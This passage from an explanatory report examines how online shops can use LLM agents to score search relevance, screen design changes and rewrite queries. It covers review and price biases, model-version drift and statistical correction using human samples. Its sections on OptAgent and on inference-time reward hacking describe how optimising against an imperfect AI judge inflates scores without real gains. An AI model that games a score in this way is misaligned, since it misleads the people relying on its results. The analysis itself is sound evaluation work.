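Naming reviews as something to consider may therefore have made agents rely on them more. The Etsy prompt also names reviews, which is another reason to remove that instruction rather than add a warning next to it.

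The sentence about price had a far stronger effect. With it, a 10% price cut raised the odds of choosing a product by 81% to 165%. Reviews counted for less as a result, but adding the sentence would be a poor way to correct a relevance label, because a low price doesn't make a product match the query.

Cherep and colleagues tested an instruction much closer to what a shop would need. They told six models, "The user doesn't put much stock in what other customers think." The models then relied less on ratings but more on price. Stating a preference generally made the models focus on the preferred feature and largely disregard the others, rather than slightly adjust how much each one counted. A shop that tries such an instruction should run paired tests that vary prices as well as reviews, to check that reducing the models' reliance on ratings hasn't made them too sensitive to price.

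The wording of the instruction also matters. When prices were missing, Song and colleagues told models that a product's website "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price". This changed how often the models chose the favoured website by at most about one percentage point. Telling them instead that the other website was usually cheap made them choose the favoured one less often, by 7 to 23 points.

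By analogy, telling the agent to "ignore missing reviews" may have little effect, while telling it that "most products without reviews on this site are simply new" may work better. The shop should make the second statement only if its own data show that it is true. A false statement could improve the average label by making the agent too generous to products that have been listed for years without selling.

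### Testing again after a change

If a shop adjusts its prompt until the agent passes a test, the final wording may work only for the products in that test. The shop should set aside some labelled pairs and edited pages, choose the remedy using the rest, and then measure its effect on the ones it set aside.

The tests also need repeating when the model changes. While Allouah and colleagues were working on their study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row of products, and the release favoured the top. With the same prompt, the release gave the top row a larger advantage in September 2025 than in August. A remedy that worked one month may therefore need checking the next, even if the shop has changed nothing.

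## Which decisions can the scores support?

How closely an agent must agree with people, and on what, depends on the decision its scores support. If an agent wrongly gives a green tumbler a low score, the mistake does little harm when a person checks the verdict. It does more harm when the shop uses such verdicts to pick a search engine, and the most harm when software rewrites customers' searches to raise the agent's scores.

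### Finding faults for a person to review

A shop can have an agent go through thousands of results and pass the ones it rates worst to a person. The exact scores matter little here, as long as a reasonable share of the flagged results have real faults. Both failures cause false alarms, but a reviewer can dismiss these quickly, for example by opening the tumbler's menu and seeing that it comes in green.

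In *Iterating Toward Better Search*, Duraj, Yetukuri and colleagues at eBay (2026) had a simulated buyer hold 2,011 conversations with a shopping assistant. Two language models scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on four measures. The researchers looked for patterns in the 65 conversations that scored 2 or less on every measure and made three changes to the assistant. When they reran all 2,011 scenarios, 25 conversations scored that badly. The same models scored both versions, and the scenarios were the ones that had prompted the changes, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

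Missed faults are a bigger problem than false alarms, because nobody reviews them. An agent that reads a page's full code won't report that customers struggle to find the colour menu, and one that overvalues popularity may pass a best-seller that doesn't fit the query. So the reviewer should also check some results that scored well.

### Comparing two search systems

When a shop compares two search engines, an error that affects both equally cancels out, so the agent only has to match people on the difference between the engines.

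Some good evidence supports this use. *Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment in Product Search* (2024) reran 718 tests of search features with trained language models in place of human evaluators. The models agreed with the people 85% to 89% of the time and never reversed a statistically significant result, though they could still have missed some differences that people found. Penha and colleagues also found that human and model rankings of film recommenders matched closely.

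The comparison fails when the engines differ in something the agent can't judge. Suppose a shop's old engine searches only titles, and 60 of its first 100 results are green tumblers. A new engine also searches the options in menus, and 75 of its first 100 results are green tumblers, 25 of which have "green" only in the menu. An agent that doesn't receive the menus counts 60 for the old engine and 50 for the new one, so the better engine looks worse. An agent that marks down products without reviews similarly underrates an engine that returns more of them.

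The scores also depend on which model is the judge. Duraj and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the same instructions, and the two models' scores differed by at least two points in 29.8% of conversations. They differed most on how helpful the assistant's replies were. Gemini gave full marks for helpfulness to 74% of conversations and Claude to only 6%, apparently because Claude gave lower scores to replies that didn't lead to an action such as putting something in the cart.

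Gemini's and Claude's scores differed by about half a point. That is 5 times the difference between two versions of the assistant when Gemini scored both, and 50 times the difference when Claude did. If a shop scored the old version with one judge and the new version with the other, the change in score would mostly reflect the switch of judge.

Both judges preferred the same version, but Claude did so very slightly, favouring it in 27.3% of conversations and the other in 26.3%, with ties in the rest. Even if these figures cover all 2,011 conversations, the margin is about 20 conversations, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 33. Gemini's preference was much clearer, at 23.2% to 15.2%. Duraj and colleagues haven't yet tested which judge better predicts what real customers prefer.

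#### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Sometimes a shop needs to know how relevant its results are, and not just which engine is better. A small human sample can then correct the agent's average:

corrected mean = agent's mean on the large sample + (people's mean − agent's mean) on the small sample

Suppose the agent gives 10,000 query-product pairs a mean relevance score of 0.40. People then score another 300 pairs, and their scores are on average 0.12 higher than the agent's for those 300. The corrected mean is 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52.

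This method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the margin of error as:

1.96 × √(σ_d² / n + σ_f² / N)

σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between the agent's and people's scores, σ_f is the standard deviation of the agent's scores, and n and N are the sizes of the small and large samples. If σ_d is 0.6, the first term is 1.96 × 0.6 / √300 = 0.068. The second term adds very little because N is large. The corrected mean is therefore 0.52, plus or minus about 0.07, and the agent's own mean of 0.40 is well below that range.

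Most of the precision comes from the 300 human labels, which alone would give a margin of 0.072. Adding 10,000 agent scores would reduce this only to 0.069, if those scores correlate with people's at 0.55, as in the Etsy check, and are equally spread out. *PPI++* (2023) gives the agent's scores less weight when they are less accurate, which would reduce the margin to about 0.060.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the weighted method to the difference between two systems and tests it on machine translation. The share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.55 would save about 30% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.3 would save 9%. Gao and colleagues conclude that automatic scores should be used to reduce human labelling rather than replace it.

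The correction is valid only if the human-labelled pairs are representative of the large sample. Suppose the agent's scores are 0.05 too low on average for 80% of pairs and 0.40 too low for the other 20%, where the listing is new or the deciding option is in a menu. The average error is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12. If people labelled only established listings with simple pages, the shop would add 0.05 instead of 0.12 and report 0.45 instead of 0.52. The labellers also have to open the menus. Otherwise, they will make some of the same errors as the agent, and the correction will not account for them.

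*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same correction to simulated survey answers and makes the same assumption about the samples. A shop could use it to correct agents' average satisfaction ratings, but the correction wouldn't reveal the complaints that agents never make.

### Screening design changes before a live test

When agents screen designs before an A/B test with real customers, rejecting a good design is a worse mistake than passing a bad one. A bad design that passes only wastes a live test, but the shop never finds out that a rejected good design would have worked. For this use, the agents need to predict whether a design will help or hurt. Li and colleagues' agents correctly predicted the direction of the change in the add-to-cart rate for 77% of shops.

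Suppose a shop has 20 designs, 10 of which would raise the add-to-cart rate, and its agents correctly identify about 77% of the good designs and 77% of the bad ones. If the shop runs live tests only on the designs the agents approve, it tests about 8 good designs and 2 bad ones. This halves the number of live tests but misses about 2 good designs. If only 4 of the 20 designs would raise the rate, the agents approve about 7, of which only about 3 are good. That is still about twice as many good designs as the shop would expect from picking 7 at random.

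The menu failure would mislead the shop about designs that change how customers find a product's options, such as replacing a dropdown with buttons. The review failure matters for designs that make ratings more or less prominent. In experiments by Cherep and colleagues, most models responded to ratings far more strongly than people did, so agents would probably overstate the benefit of showing stars in larger type. An accuracy of 77% on whole themes is weak evidence that agents can judge either kind of change.

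### Optimising for the score

Optimisation needs the closest agreement because the software actively looks for high scores, and some scores are high only because the agent has made a mistake. The clearest example is OptAgent, which searches for the wording of a query that gets the highest score from its simulated shoppers. Handa and colleagues report these averages for 1,000 queries:

| Method | Agents' score | Change from the original query |
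|---|---|---|
| Customer's original query | 0.6100 | – |
| One rewrite | 0.5509 | −9.7% |
| Best of eight rewrites | 0.7199 | +18.0% |
| OptAgent | 0.7441 | +22.0% |

The unrounded gain in F, the score that guided OptAgent's search, is 21.98% over the original query and 3.36% over the best of eight rewrites. These results show that OptAgent is good at finding wordings with a high F. People labelled 287 items from all the methods, but the paper doesn't report their scores for each method separately, so it provides no direct evidence that people find OptAgent's results more relevant than those of the original query.

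The percentages also depend on how the researchers coded the labels. If they had used 1, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and −1, the same improvement would be about 9% instead of 22%. Either way, the improvement is roughly equivalent to 14 in every 100 products moving up one step, for example from partially to fully relevant.

#### How much of the gain could be luck?

The rewrite with the highest score is often one that the agents have overrated, even if they have no systematic bias. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often someone who has overestimated the item's value.

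A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for the best of eight rewrites. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. One rewrite scored 0.551 on average and the best of eight scored 0.720, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 between rewrites of the same query. Some of that variation reflects real differences in relevance, and the rest is error. The expected true gain from picking the highest score shrinks in proportion to the real share:

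| Share of the variance that is real | True score of the chosen rewrite | Gain over the original query (0.610) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.720 | +0.110 |
| 75% | 0.678 | +0.068 |
| 50% | 0.635 | +0.025 |
| 35% | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| 25% | 0.593 | −0.017 |

If less than about 35% of the variance were real, the chosen rewrites would on average be worse than what customers had typed, even though they scored 18% higher. This assumes the single rewrites were typical of the eight, which may not be true if the prompts differed, though the published score for the best of five rewrites, 0.6965, fits the same spread.

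OptAgent's lead over the best of eight rewrites may also come partly from having more chances at a high score. Going from five rewrites to eight raised the score by 0.0234, almost as much as OptAgent's lead of 0.0242. The researchers chose eight to match the average number of queries in OptAgent's search, but OptAgent's agents score five wordings in each of four rounds, which makes 20 scorings. Many of these wordings are kept from the previous round, but scoring them again gives each another chance of a lucky result. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of scorings.

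Rescoring the winning wordings with new runs, and reporting only the new scores, would remove the inflation caused by luck but not the systematic errors.

#### Choosing between wordings of the same query

The agents' correlation of 0.552 with people was measured across many different queries, so it doesn't show how well the agents can choose between rewrites of the same query. Before any rewriting, searches about a fandom averaged 0.73 and rare queries 0.50. An agent could agree with people that the fandom searches return better results, yet be poor at telling which of eight rewrites of a rare query is best.

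*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this gap for chatbot answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have brought.

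Part of the problem was that GPT-5 gave two answers the same score about 67% of the time. Ties are probably much rarer at Etsy, where each score combines about 300 labels, so the loss may be smaller there. On one set of pairs, asking which of two answers was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. A shop could similarly show an agent the results of two wordings side by side, although Landesberg found that the benefit was less consistent when choosing among four answers.

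#### How the search could favour heavily reviewed products

If the agents mark down products without reviews, OptAgent will tend to choose wordings that return established products. Suppose one wording returns ten fully relevant products, four of them without reviews, and another returns nine fully relevant products and one partially relevant one, all with many reviews. People would give the first wording an average of 1.0 and the second 0.9. If the agents mark down half of the unreviewed products by one step, the first wording's average falls to 0.8, and OptAgent chooses the second.

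This is an inference from how the system works. Handa and colleagues don't report whether the chosen wordings returned products with more reviews than the original queries did. Complaints about missing reviews could also enter the feedback that OptAgent uses to revise a wording. This probably matters less, because removing these revisions lowered the final score by only 0.3%.

#### Can a noisy score still guide a search?

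Handa and colleagues accept that their score is a noisy estimate of a query's quality. They argue that this noise is a good reason to use a genetic algorithm, because it keeps several wordings at once. A method that repeatedly improves a single wording could more easily get stuck on one that is only slightly better than similar wordings.

Keeping several wordings in the search may help with random errors. If a good wording gets a low score by chance in one round, similar wordings may survive and lead the search back to it. But it doesn't help with systematic errors. If agents always mark down unreviewed products, a wider search is more likely to find a wording that avoids those products.

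Optimising for an imperfect score can still produce real improvements. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used Umbrela, a model that labels relevance, to reorder the results of search systems entered in TREC, a long-running evaluation programme. The reordered results were better according to human labels too, but Umbrela's labels greatly overstated their quality. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. The two sets of labels also disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering.

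OptAgent may likewise improve Etsy's searches by less than its scores suggest, and searching longer for high-scoring rewrites might not always help. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, true quality can follow four patterns as selection for an imperfect score gets stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. To find out which pattern applies, a shop needs people to compare the results of the original and rewritten queries without knowing which is which.

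### Who bears the systematic errors?

Correcting the average doesn't correct the scores of individual listings. In the earlier example, the agent scored established listings 0.05 too low and new or menu-dependent listings 0.40 too low. Adding 0.12 to every score makes the average right, but the established listings are now 0.07 too high and the new or menu-dependent ones are still 0.28 too low.

If the shop only reports the average score, sellers suffer no direct harm. If it uses the scores to decide which products customers see, new sellers and sellers whose products come in many colours or sizes lose exposure. New sellers could get stuck in a loop where fewer people see their products, so they sell less and collect fewer of the reviews that would raise their scores. None of the studies discussed here measured this loop.

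The two groups also differ in what they can do about it. A seller can move the most popular colour into the title, but an honest seller can't quickly produce reviews. Allouah and colleagues tested how much rewriting a listing can help when agents do the buying. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's description in each category, using information about competitors' sales. In three-quarters of cases, the product's share of purchases didn't change significantly, but some gains were large. One mouse pad's share rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer, it rose by 2 points, which was not significant.

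A shop that ranks products by an agent's scores would give sellers a reason to write their listings for that agent. Sellers with the time and tools to do so would benefit most, and titles that list every available colour would be harder for customers to read.

### Why a check expires when the model changes

When a shop checks an agent against people, the result applies only to the version of the model it tested. In the study by Allouah and colleagues, two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash responded differently to the same products on the page. Being in the top row lowered a product's odds of being chosen by about 7% in the preview version and raised them by about 80% in the official release.

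The brands of office lamp and toilet paper that the agents chose most often also changed after the update, and one Fitbit watch's share of purchases fell by about 25 percentage points. Google also withdrew the preview, so a shop that had checked its choices against people's couldn't keep using it.

A model update can therefore look like a change in the search engine. Suppose the old model scored results 0.12 too low on average and the new one scores them only 0.02 too low. The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.50 even though the search results are the same. If the shop still adds the old correction of 0.12, it reports 0.62 when the true figure is 0.52.

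*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) recommends repeating the comparison with people for new model versions and new subject areas. The shop can test a new model without new human labels if it has saved the listings as the annotators saw them. The new model labels the same 300 pairs, and the shop recalculates the correction. At the Etsy study's prices, this would cost about $2 for all five agents. The shop should also rerun its paired page tests, because an update could reduce the average error but increase the penalty for missing reviews.

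The human sample also goes out of date as the catalogue and the search engine change. Three hundred pairs from last year's results may include few of the products a new engine returns, and so no longer be representative. A shop that changes its search engine and its model at the same time needs new human labels as well.
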